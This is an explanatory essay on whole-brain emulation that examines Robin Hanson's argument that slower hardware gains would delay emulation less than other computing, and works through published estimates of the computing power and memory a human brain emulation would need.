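# Whole-brain emulation and how hardware slowdowns would affect its timeline

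## What is whole-brain emulation, and what has to exist before one can run?

Whole-brain emulation, also called "uploading", is a proposed technology for running a copy of a particular brain on a computer. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run the model on suitable hardware. A faithful enough model would behave essentially like the original brain, with the same memories, skills and habits. The standard description is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Nobody has yet built a convincing emulation of any animal. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (October 2025), Schons judged that no existing brain model, even of a worm one millimetre long, was fully accurate biologically.

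The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about emulation since the 1990s, has argued that slower progress in computer hardware would delay emulation less than most other uses of computers. Whether he is right depends on what an emulation needs from a computer and whether hardware will be the last requirement to be met.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that makes a new computer behave like an old one, so that old software runs on it unchanged. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared uploading a brain to "porting" software to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the software. Years later, in an interview with John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he described two ways to move an old program to a new computer. A programmer can watch the program, guess how it works and write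 a new one that does the same things, or write an emulator and run the old program as it is.

Sandberg and Bostrom use the same contrast for brains. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. In their formal version, x(t) is the state of a brain at time t, I is its inputs and O is its outputs. One rule gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and another turns the state into behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer running its own rules F and G simulates the brain if, given a matching starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

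Taken strictly, this definition would rule out emulating any brain. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until the outputs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom answer that brains work despite being noisy. A model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise would follow a course the original brain could just as well have taken, and they suggest counting that as success.

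*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2008 distinction and illustrates it with a diary. Suppose an engineer trains a large language model on a person's entire diary. The model will reproduce the writer's style and opinions well. If someone asks it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory, or report that there was none. More training on the diary would not fix this, because the diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages.

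### The brain's parts, and how finely to copy them

A neuron is a cell that collects electrical signals from other neurons. When enough signals arrive close together in time, it fires a brief pulse, called a spike, which travels along its output fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. Synapses vary in how strongly they affect the receiving cell, and their strengths change with use. This change is called plasticity, and neuroscientists think its longer-lasting forms underlie learning and memory. An emulation without long-term plasticity might start with all of a person's memories, but it could not form new ones.

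A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The number of synapses is much less certain, and Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. The best count covers only the neocortex, the folded outer sheet, and found 164 trillion, give or take 17%. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds most of the neurons (about 69 billion) but seems to add few synapses. A Japanese team that modelled it from anatomical data used 5.4 trillion. Adding the two gives roughly 170 trillion, a reasonable working total for the whole brain, or about 2,000 synapses per neuron. Because there are so many more synapses than neurons, they often account for most of the computing in a brain model.

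Models of a neuron vary in how much detail they include. The simplest spiking model, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, treats the cell as a single point with one voltage. Incoming signals raise the voltage, which leaks away over time. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. A more detailed model divides the cell into compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels (the pores that let charge in and out), so that signals can interact along the cell's branches. Finer models add the chemistry inside the cell, and the finest would track single molecules.

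Emulation depends on there being a level of detail below which the brain's workings can be ignored. A program that emulates an old computer tracks its bits but not the electrons in its circuits, because the electrons don't affect the result as long as the bits are right. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains have a similar cut-off, which they call scale separation, somewhere between the atom and the whole organ, and they accept that emulation is infeasible without one. In an informal poll at their workshop nearly two decades ago, a small group put the likely level between networks of spiking neurons and models that include the concentrations of chemicals in each compartment. Experiments have not settled the matter since. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail as a central open question, and the answer changes the computing requirement by many orders of magnitude.

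They also set minimum criteria. A "whole brain" model must include at least 90% of the neurons in the original brain. A minimal emulation needs, among other things, an accurate connectome (a map of all the neurons and the synapses between them), neurons modelled as multiple compartments, and full plasticity, including the growth and loss of connections. A team under the mathematician Jianfeng Feng at Fudan University has run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. But the team modelled each neuron as a single point and set the connections statistically, using brain scans that resolve blocks of tissue three millimetres across. By these criteria the model was a human-sized simulation rather than an emulation, although people in the field, including Schons, often use "emulation" more loosely.

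### A scan, a model and a computer

Running an emulation of a person requires three abilities, which Sandberg and Bostrom describe as scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running that model.

The scan has to capture structure down to the synapse. Current methods destroy the brain. Researchers preserve the tissue chemically after death, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

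A connectome is not enough to run an emulation. It shows which neurons connect, but an electron microscope records little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a cell fires. Scientists have to use other experiments to work out rules for how each kind of cell and synapse responds to its inputs. In his interview with Horgan, Hanson says engineers need to know only how each type of brain cell processes signals, not why the whole arrangement produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly agree, but they add that some higher-level understanding is necessary to know which data matter and to test whether a model works. The 2025 evidence gives more support to their more cautious view, since Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

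The model also needs a physical or virtual body to give it senses and a way to act. Hanson expected that an upload cut off from the world would probably go mad.

Then there is the computer. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned the whole list into a simple rule: emulation arrives when the last of its ingredients does. In symbols,

T(emulation) = max[T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience)],

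where T(hardware) is the date when some project can afford enough computing power. The rule has a large consequence for any argument about hardware. Suppose, with invented dates, that the computer would be ready in 2040, the scan in 2045 and the model in 2055. A slowdown that held the computer back by ten years would not delay emulation at all. One that held it back by twenty years would delay emulation by five.

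In real projects, the three ingredients are harder to separate. Tracing neurons through the images takes a lot of computing, and researchers need computers to test their models, so slower hardware could also hold back scanning and brain modelling. A mass market unrelated to emulation pays for improvements in computers, whereas scanning and modelling rely largely on smaller, less steady research budgets. Whether those two are now the slower part depends on recent progress in neuroscience.

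### What the computer has to do

Most brain models advance in small time steps, typically a tenth of a millisecond. In a clock-driven simulation, the computer updates every neuron and every synapse at each step, or 10,000 times per second of brain activity. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Human neurons at rest often fire 0.5 to 4 times a second, so event-driven simulations can skip a great many synapse updates.

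Processor speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth all limit how quickly the machine gets through a step. Engineers measure processor speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications, for instance) per second. Large brain models now tend to run on GPUs, chips first designed for graphics that do many such operations at once. Memory capacity, in bytes, is how much data the machine can hold ready for its processors, and an emulation needs enough for the current state of every neuron and synapse. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second a processor can read from that memory or write to it. If bandwidth is low, a fast processor sits idle much of the time until data for the next batch of synapses arrives.

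The last property is the interconnect, the set of links that carry data between chips. No single chip can hold a human brain model, so designers spread the neurons over many chips, and a spike from a neuron on one chip often has to reach neurons on others. The Fudan team's model ran on about 14,000 GPUs and took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity, which is about 120 times slower than real time. Schons attributes the slow pace to the connections between the GPUs.

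Moore's law originally meant that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name for the steady fall in the price of computing. In Sandberg's model, it means growth in computing power per dollar, so the doubling time is how many years it takes for a dollar to buy twice as much computing power. Memory capacity, memory bandwidth and interconnect each have their own doubling times, which may differ from the processor's. A "hardware slowdown" can therefore mean a slowdown in any of these, and only some of them may affect an emulation.

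### Three meanings of "feasible"

Forecasts of emulation are often unclear about which milestone they predict. First-run feasibility means that somebody can run one emulation, at any price and any speed. Real-time feasibility means that an emulation can run at the speed of a human mind. Wage-competitive feasibility, the sense that matters for Hanson's economics, means that an hour of an emulation's work costs no more than an hour of a human worker's. Hanson told Horgan that the "age of em" ("em" is his short word for an emulation) begins when ems are cheap enough to displace humans in almost all jobs.

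A project that wants only a first run can get around slow hardware by spending more or by accepting a slower emulation. Sandberg points out that a slowed-down run needs proportionally less computing power, so a project that accepted one could succeed years before real-time hardware existed. It would still need as much memory, because the machine has to hold the state of every synapse however rarely it updates that state. Slower progress in processors would therefore do little to postpone a first run, but a slower fall in memory prices could postpone it considerably.

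For a real-time emulation, the only remaining option is to spend more. A sponsor with enough money can buy more processors, but more processors have to exchange more data, and beyond some point the connections between them limit the emulation's speed regardless of budget. Real-time emulation is therefore the milestone most vulnerable to a slowdown in interconnect progress.

Spending more on hardware or running an emulation (an "em") more slowly doesn't make its work cheaper than a human's. According to Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, the hardware cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range, so an em at half speed costs about half as much per hour and gets half as much done. Without a more efficient model, only cheaper hardware can bring the cost below human wages, so a slower fall in computing prices directly delays the date when ems can compete.

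The milestones can be decades apart. Sandberg considers projects with up to a billion dollars to spend on computing, and takes a million dollars per emulation as roughly the point where emulations compete with people. That figure is reasonable, since a million-dollar machine that runs around the clock for five years costs about $23 an hour before electricity. Getting from a billion dollars to a million takes about ten halvings of the price. If the price halves every two years, wage-competitive emulations would follow a billion-dollar one after 20 years. If it halves every four years, they would follow after 40, even if the slowdown had not delayed the first one.

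The human wage may also be the wrong benchmark for an emulation's cost. *The Age of Em* assumes that other kinds of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrive. But Schons wrote in 2025 that language models surpass people in many cognitive tasks, and an emulation that has to undercut such systems would need even cheaper hardware than one competing with human workers.

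All three milestones could also arrive together. If the scan or the brain model comes last, computing may by then be so cheap and plentiful that the first emulation runs faster than a human mind and costs less than a worker's wage. Researchers call this surplus of computing power a hardware overhang. In that case, a hardware slowdown would shrink the overhang without delaying the first emulation.

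## Why would slower hardware gains delay emulation less than other computing?

Hanson made this argument in a short blog post from March 2013, *Slowing Computer Gains*. He expected engineers to keep improving the basic parts of computers at a steady rate, but expected each major change in chip design to make those improvements harder to use. Growth in the economic value people get from computers would therefore slow with each change. Emulation would avoid part of this slowdown because its computations already have the form that the new chips require.

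### Three changes in chip design

Computing was already becoming more parallel when Hanson wrote. For decades, manufacturers had made each processor faster, and old programs sped up without anyone rewriting them. In the 2000s that improvement slowed sharply, and manufacturers began putting more processors on each chip instead. A program gains from extra processors only if a programmer can divide its work into pieces that run at the same time. Such programs are harder to write, and some tasks can hardly be divided because each step needs the result of the one before. Hanson concluded that, in economic terms, hardware gains had already slowed.

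He expected the move to 3D chips to cause another slowdown within about a decade. As chip features become harder to shrink, manufacturers can stack layers of circuits. To get the full benefit, programmers may have to rewrite their software again, this time to keep each processor's data in nearby memory as well as divide up the work.

Hanson thought the biggest change would be a switch to reversible computing. Ordinary chips constantly erase information, and physics sets a minimum amount of energy needed to erase each bit. Once chips reach that minimum, they can save more energy only by erasing less, and the known way to do so involves running them more slowly. Manufacturers would then have to give up part of each improvement to run chips more slowly, leaving less for extra computing. Quantum computers get most of the press coverage, but he expected them to play only a small and distant role,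 as special-purpose processors inside ordinary machines.

### The factors of four and two

Hanson doubted all this would slow the rate of useful gains by more than a factor of four over the next half century. Whatever steady progress would have brought in 50 years was therefore "pretty likely to happen within 200 years". If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, for example, 50 years of steady progress bring 25 doublings, or an improvement of about 34 million times. For emulation, he doubted the factor would be much more than two. He did not turn that into years, but by the same arithmetic emulation might have to wait about 100 years for the same improvement.

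He explains only briefly why he treats emulation differently, saying that it is "already nicely parallel, including with matching memory usage". A brain's neurons all work at once, and each responds only to its own state and the spikes that reach it, so different processors can update different neurons during the same time step and then exchange spikes. Memory can be divided the same way, because each processor mostly needs data about its own neurons and the synapses on them, and can keep those data close by. Programmers would write an emulation to run in parallel from the start, with no older serial program to convert. The slowdowns from parallel and 3D chips come largely from the work of adapting software, so emulation would avoid most of them and face mainly the slowdown from reversible computing.

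The post contains no calculation behind the factor of two. However, a short proof that Hanson added to *A Future Of Pipes* (2013), a post from that November, suggests where such a number could come from. Suppose N reversible processors run at speed s, so that the total amount of computing is V = Ns. Each processor costs p. Energy and cooling cost qs² per processor, because a chip running twice as fast performs twice as many operations and wastes twice as much energy on each. The cost of a unit of computing is then

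C/V = p/s + qs.

This cost is lowest when s = √(p/q). At that speed the two terms are equal, so half the budget goes on hardware and half on energy and cooling, and a unit of computing costs 2√(pq). If q stays the same, cutting the price of processors to a quarter only halves the price of computing, and when processor prices fall steadily, the price of computing falls at half the rate. If q also falls, the slowdown is smaller.

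Hanson did not connect this proof to his estimate for emulation, so their agreement may be a coincidence. Still, the proof supports the factor of two better than the original post does, at least for the reversible stage.

The formula also holds only if many slow processors are as useful as a few fast ones, which is true only for work that can be split among them easily. A program that can't be split would run more slowly on reversible chips. Reversible computing would therefore give emulation a further advantage over serial software, which Hanson's post leaves out. Quanta Magazine (2025) supports this reasoning, reporting that running reversible chips more slowly and using more of them saves energy overall.

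Quanta gave artificial intelligence, whose computations also often run in parallel, as an example of a suitable use. Hanson's reasons explain why a slowdown would delay emulation less than it would delay serial software, but they don't give emulation a clear advantage over AI systems that also divide their work among thousands of chips.

### Weak points

The factors of four and two are Hanson's judgments. He did not say how much each change in chip design contributes, or what evidence would show he was wrong. A commenter on the post had found only ambiguous sources on whether parallel computing slows economic gains, and asked for a good one showing that it does.

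The step from 50 years to 200 is also imprecise. Hanson's limit on the slowdown covers the next half century, but his conclusion depends on the limit holding for two centuries, and he expected further slowing over "the next century or so". But the full factor of four would not apply from the first year, so some progress would come sooner than his figures imply.

The timeline for emulation depends heavily on when reversible computing becomes necessary, since by Hanson's reasoning progress in emulation would hardly slow before then. He gave two dates in the same post, first about 2035 and then, in his summary, about 2030. In November he repeated the later date. A year later, Sandberg extrapolated trends in energy efficiency and found that his scenarios increasingly approached or passed the limit only after 2050. If Sandberg is right, emulation would progress at the full rate for longer, and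 100 years would be too pessimistic even on Hanson's assumptions.

A more serious objection also came from the comments. Shrinking the features on a chip made transistors more energy-efficient and also cheaper, because the same manufacturing steps produced more of them. Stacking layers does neither, so the commenter concluded that 3D chips would be nearly irrelevant unless the manufacturing process became much cheaper. This weakens the case for treating emulation as an exception, because emulation avoids only the cost of adapting software. It needs an enormous number of transistors, so if they stopped getting cheaper, it would cost more than if prices had kept falling, even if its work divides easily among processors.

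Engineers know how to make a computation reversible when it takes an input, works on it and returns an output. An artificial agent instead runs indefinitely, observes the world and talks to others, and Hanson asked in *Reversible Agents* (1992) whether these activities unavoidably use extra energy. This question applies to the reversible stage because an emulated person would be such an agent. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes emulations on reversible hardware that interact and then cooperate to reverse their messages later. That coordination is a burden that a self-contained calculation would not have, and neither the factor of two nor the square-root formula allows for it.

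### Later versions of the argument

Hanson's book, published in 2016 and revised in 2018, keeps the main premises. On the book's website, he describes emulation hardware as "very parallel" and expects reversible hardware to make emulations much more energy-efficient than human brains running at the same speed. Emulations would spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling, the same even split as in the 2013 proof. He also expects limits on device speed to push programmers towards parallel software and greatly reduce the use of programs that can only run serially. The contrast between emulation and ordinary software therefore remains, but the chapter summaries on hardware and energy give no slowdown factors.

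In the book, Hanson forecasts that cheap emulations will arrive "within perhaps a century". In a later talk, also called *The Age of Em*, he again listed "cheap, fast parallel computers" among the requirements and thought that all of them might plausibly be ready within roughly a century. This fits the 100 years implied by his 2013 post, but the two estimates differ in scope because the forecast also covers progress in scanning and in modelling brain cells.

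His claims about speed rely even more heavily on parallelism. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he assumed that cost would rise roughly in proportion to speed, up to perhaps ten million times human speed. The book gives a range of at least a million times faster or slower than human speed. At the top of either range, an emulation would have to spread one brain over vastly more hardware than it needs at human speed, and its processors would have far less time to exchange spikes. The argument about slowdowns could hold for emulations that run at human speed even if the very fast ones turned out to be impossible.

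### The claims that need testing

Emulation can be split efficiently across more chips only until the traffic of spikes between them becomes the limit. After that, it needs faster connections as well as cheaper chips. The Fudan team's human-sized model ran slowly, which suggests that this limit already matters at the scale of a human brain.

"Matching memory usage" could mean that an emulation needs about as much memory for each unit of processing power as computers usually have, or that each processor can keep its data nearby. Sandberg gives some support for the first reading. He left storage out of his model because he thought projects would very likely have enough of it many years before they had enough processing power. But the balance between memory and processing power also depends on how fast the emulation runs, since a slower one needs less processing power but just as much memory.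 According to *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, an article from AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, Hanson reasons that slowing an emulation saves money only until memory becomes the main cost. An emulation at human speed might need about the same balance as ordinary computers have, while a very slow one might need far more memory for each processor. Even with enough memory, data may not reach the processors quickly enough.

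The size of the slowdown is easier to check, because people have recorded computer prices for decades. *Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2015) reported that computing power per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years over the previous quarter century. At the pace of the latest six to eight years, tenfold growth would take 10 to 16 years, or 2.5 to 4 times as long. Part of the evidence was theoretical peak speed, the most a chip could do if all its arithmetic units were busy. Badly adapted software doesn't affect that figure, so the hardware itself seems to have been improving more slowly for its price. Emulation cannot avoid that kind of slowdown, which also runs against Hanson's premise of steady gains at the lowest level. Six to eight years is a short period, though, and the slowdown looks smaller against a longer trend. Floating-point performance per dollar had grown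 tenfold about every 7.7 years since the 1940s, and the recent pace was only 1.3 to 2.1 times slower than that.

Even if Hanson is right about this, slower hardware delays the first emulation only if hardware is the last requirement to be met. In Sandberg's simulations, hardware came last in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With an older set of computer prices, hardware came last in 32% and neuroscience in 51%. Both results depend heavily on Sandberg's guesses about how long the research will take. Some of the remaining work has little to do with the price of computing. According to a recent memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, chemically preparing a brain for scanning takes at least several weeks. Beyond that, the time depends on how many machines the technicians have, and finishing in a month instead of a year would take twelve times as many.

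## How much computing power and memory would a human emulation need?

How long a hardware slowdown would delay emulation depends on how much more computing power emulation needs than computers now provide. Published estimates for running a human brain in real time range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, hardware would take about 100 years to go from the lowest estimate to the highest. The estimates differ mostly because it is uncertain how detailed the simulation must be.

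### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom sorted brain models into eleven levels, adapting a list from workshop participant John Fiala. For most levels, they estimated the processing power needed by multiplying the number of things a model would track by the operations each one needs per time step and the number of steps per second. They gave no such estimate for the two coarsest levels, which describe the brain as a set of modules or connected regions, or for the finest, which includes quantum effects.

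| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each compartment | 10²² | 10¹⁶ |
| 6 | Also about 100 chemical concentrations per compartment | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁹ |
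| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ |
| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10³⁰ | 10²¹ |
| 10 | Every molecule's position and velocity | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

The usual range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s covers levels 3 to 9, and level 10 looks hopeless. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulations of individual atoms usually cover nanoseconds or less of real time, and only a few microseconds on the best hardware. They expect researchers to use such simulations to set the parameters of coarser models.

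Fiala thought an emulation would need at least level 4 to preserve what is specific to one person's brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, chemical signalling and random synaptic behaviour contribute. Other participants put the minimum for individual traits at level 5. The workshop's rough consensus was levels 4 to 6, but two people were more hopeful about coarser models. Another two suspected that the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9, until researchers learned what they could leave out.

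Even that consensus leaves a ten-million-fold range in computing power, or about 47 years of progress at the same doubling time. Level 5 needs 10,000 times as much computing power as level 4 because Sandberg and Bostrom gave each neuron 10,000 compartments, about one per synapse, and ran detailed equations in every one. Memory grows only 125-fold between levels 4 and 6. If emulation requires finer detail, it will therefore need much more processing power per byte of memory.

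These are order-of-magnitude figures, and some of the arithmetic is loose. The level 4 inputs (10¹⁵ connections, ten operations each and 1,000 steps per second) multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten times the figure in the table.

The usual range for memory, 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, contains a much larger mistake. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat this range from the 2008 roadmap. The upper figure is for a model with 10¹¹ neurons, 10,000 compartments per neuron and 14 bytes per compartment. Those inputs give 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14 petabytes (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes). The published figure is too high by a factor of 10¹¹, which is the error that multiplying by the number of neurons twice would produce.

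### One estimate in full

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two reference scenarios for 2025, a simplified lower bound and a "moderately complex" one that falls between levels 4 and 5. In the second scenario, each neuron has five compartments, and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations calculate each compartment's voltage from the flow of sodium, potassium and other ions through the cell's channels. Each synapse follows the Tsodyks–Markram model, which gives it a limited supply of resources for sending signals. Every spike uses up some of the supply, which then recovers. Heavy use can therefore briefly weaken or strengthen a synapse, but the scenario doesn't include lasting changes from learning.

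Each time step takes about 69 operations per compartment, or 345 per neuron. At 10,000 steps per second, each neuron requires 3.45 million FLOP/s. A synapse requires only about eight operations per step, or 80,000 FLOP/s, but there are about 2,000 synapses for every neuron.

Neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Total: about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

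The total computing requirement is about 14 times the capacity of an exascale supercomputer (10¹⁸ FLOP/s), and synapses account for 98% of it. This total is a thousandth of the 2008 figure for level 5, mainly because it is based on five compartments per neuron instead of 10,000.

At 16 bytes per synapse, an emulation with 170 trillion synapses would need about 2.7 petabytes of memory. Sixteen bytes can hold four 32-bit numbers, such as the synapse's three changing values and the address of the neuron it feeds. Data for the neurons themselves would add less than a hundredth of a petabyte, even at 100 bytes each. Sixteen bytes per synapse is tight, though, because each synapse also has its own fixed strength and signal delay. A 32-bit address can also distinguish only 4.3 billion neurons, so programmers would have to number the neurons separately within each part of the machine.

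Storing the changing values as 16-bit numbers would cut the total to about 1.7 petabytes. But a 16-bit number holds only about three decimal digits, so adding 0.0001 to a synapse strength of 1 would leave it unchanged. That might be harmless in a model that doesn't learn, but it would be a problem in one where memories build up through many tiny changes.

The online summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives requirements of about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory for emulating a human brain. The worked estimate agrees with both figures.

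The lower-bound scenario uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which take between 4 and 40 operations per millisecond to simulate. All 86 billion need at most 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly a hundredth of what Hodgkin–Huxley neurons need, or less. Each synapse produces a current that rises and fades in a fixed way after each spike. Modeling this takes two changing values per synapse and roughly four operations per step to update them, so the synapses would still need about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 1.4 petabytes. The total therefore falls only by half, even with neurons a hundred times simpler, as long as the program updates every synapse at every step.

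Both scenarios also depend on the number of synapses. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) assume about 10¹⁵, which they call conservative. With that many synapses, the moderately complex scenario would need 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 16 petabytes of memory, about six times as much of each. The best synapse counts support the lower number used in the scenarios.

The Fudan team's human-sized model, with 47.8 trillion synapses, provides a rough check on these estimates from a real machine. Wang and Aimone estimate that it used about a tenth of the computing power of an exascale machine, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. It ran about 120 times slower than real time, so simulating each second of brain activity took enough machine time for about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Scaling up to 170 trillion synapses gives about 4 × 10¹⁹, three times the estimate for the moderately complex scenario,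 even though the Fudan neurons were much simpler. Operation counts leave out the time processors spend waiting for data, which is substantial in real machines.

### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

Most of the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations go to synapses where nothing is happening. If a neuron fires once a second, each of its synapses has a spike to handle in only one step out of 10,000. Event-driven simulation can skip the rest because, between spikes, the values in a Tsodyks–Markram synapse return to rest along a known curve. Let x be the fraction of the synapse's resources available and τ its recovery time. After a quiet interval Δt,

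x(t + Δt) = 1 − (1 − x(t)) e^(−Δt/τ).

The program can go a second without updating the synapse, then use this formula to calculate the value that 10,000 small steps would have reached.

When a neuron fires, the program looks up its roughly 2,000 outgoing synapses and schedules a spike to reach each one after the right delay. When the spike arrives, the program checks how long ago it last updated that synapse and uses formulas like the one above to bring the synapse's three values up to date. It then subtracts the resources the spike uses, passes the resulting current to the receiving neuron and records the time.

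Each of the three formulas takes about 25 operations, mostly to calculate the exponential. Other arithmetic and bookkeeping bring the total to about 100 operations per event. At one spike per second, a synapse therefore needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, or 800 times less. At three spikes per second, it needs about 270 times less.

The program still has to update every compartment of each neuron 10,000 times a second. This is because the Hodgkin–Huxley equations have no simple formula for calculating a later state directly, and the voltage in a neuron's branches can keep changing when no spike arrives.

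| FLOP/s | Clock-driven | Event-driven, one spike per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Synapses | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Total | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |

Overall, the computation falls by a factor of about 44. Even if the synapses required no computation, the neurons would limit the reduction to 47-fold. For a human brain, that limit rules out the reduction of "several orders of magnitude" that Zanichelli and colleagues report for this scenario, in which the neurons are still updated at every time step.

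In practice the saving would be smaller. Spikes cause updates at scattered places in memory, which GPUs handle badly, and many spikes have to travel between chips. If neurons fire five times a second and these overheads make each synaptic update take nine times as long, the simulation would run only about 13 times faster than the clock-driven version. A speedup of 10 to 50 times seems reasonable, but nobody appears to have measured it on a machine large enough for a human brain.

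Sandberg and Bostrom expected an event-driven program to save almost no time over a clock-driven one. In their formula, a clock-driven program makes N/Δt neuron updates and delivers F × N × p spikes per second, where N is the number of neurons, Δt is now the time step, F is the firing rate and p is the number of synapses per neuron. An event-driven program handles only the F × N × p spikes. If each neuron fires once per second and has 10,000 synapses, and the time step is a tenth of a millisecond, both terms come to 10,000 per neuron per second, so the two methods take about equally long.

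The two reports differ because they start from different clock-driven programs. Sandberg and Bostrom's program updates neurons at every step but updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, so it already avoids most of the unnecessary computation. Zanichelli and colleagues start from a program that updates every neuron and synapse at every step. Programmers know how to avoid those extra updates, so about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is a better estimate of what this level of detail requires than 1.4 × 10¹⁹, before allowing for idle processors.

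The reduction in computing is far larger in the lower-bound scenario. A point neuron can add the currents from all similar synapses into one running total, so handling a spike takes perhaps ten operations. The whole brain would then need roughly 2 to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, over a thousand times less than when the program updates every synapse at every step. Memory requirements barely change in either scenario.

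### What the scenarios leave out

Both scenarios omit long-term plasticity, which an emulation needs in order to form new memories.

Simulating changes in synapse strength could require little extra processing. In one common rule, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. The program needs to apply this rule only when a neuron fires. At 100 operations per synapse per second, the rule adds about 5% to the event-driven total.

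Other models base learning on the calcium level in each synapse, which changes continuously. If one calcium update takes eight operations, updating every synapse 100 times a second adds a little over 40% to the event-driven total. At 1,000 times a second, the total becomes about five times as large. Updating calcium at every time step would eliminate the saving from event-driven simulation. How much computation learning adds therefore depends on how often the model has to update calcium levels, which experiments have not yet settled.

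The extra memory is harder to avoid. For each synapse that learns, an emulation has to store values such as traces of recent spikes, the calcium level and whether a change is becoming permanent. If these take another 16 bytes, the total doubles to about 5.4 petabytes. Some models of synaptic chemistry include more than 30 substances, and storing 30 concentrations per synapse as 32-bit numbers would add about 20 petabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a few values per synapse would probably reproduce most of the plasticity seen in experiments. They were less sure whether an emulation could leave out gene activity, which long-term changes in neurons require.

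The scenarios also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that can spread through tissue and change the way many cells respond. A program could track them on a grid of cubes ten micrometres across. A brain of 1.4 litres contains 1.4 trillion such cubes, fewer than one for every hundred synapses. (Sandberg and Bostrom give a million times as many, apparently by mistake.) Tracking even ten chemicals in each cube would take only about 0.06 petabytes of memory. Learning what each chemical does to each type of cell is harder.

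Both totals also omit glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and nobody knows how much of their activity an emulation needs. If they were as numerous as neurons and took as much computation to simulate, they would add only 2% to the clock-driven total but nearly double the event-driven one.

A simulated body and surroundings would add little computing power to the total. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures imply about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a detailed body and several times that for a convincing environment, well under 1% of even the event-driven total. Fitting the model to a brain's data before running it could take much more computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues did not estimate the amount because it varies so much with the model and the data.

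### How detailed the neurons have to be

Once synapses take little computation to simulate, neurons account for about 95% of the processing, so the choice of neuron model matters a great deal. A comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which Sandberg and Bostrom include, suggests that simple models can do well. His own two-variable model reproduces 21 features of real neurons' firing with 13 operations per millisecond, while a one-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model reproduces 19 and needs 1,200. However, Zanichelli and colleagues note that accurate results from Izhikevich's model can require hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond. His model also leaves out the cell's branches.

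Five compartments may be enough to capture the main interactions along a neuron's branches. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a review in which models with only a few compartments could perform most of the computations known to matter biologically, except possibly some nonlinear effects in the branches.

Human neurons may be especially hard to simplify. In *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026) trained small artificial neural networks to predict the spikes and voltage of 24 detailed neuron models from their inputs. They scored a neuron as more complex when the networks predicted its spikes less well. The shape of a neuron's branches and nonlinear effects at its synapses both raised the score. This is evidence against modelling each human neuron as a single point, but it doesn't show how much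 of the extra complexity affects thought or behaviour.

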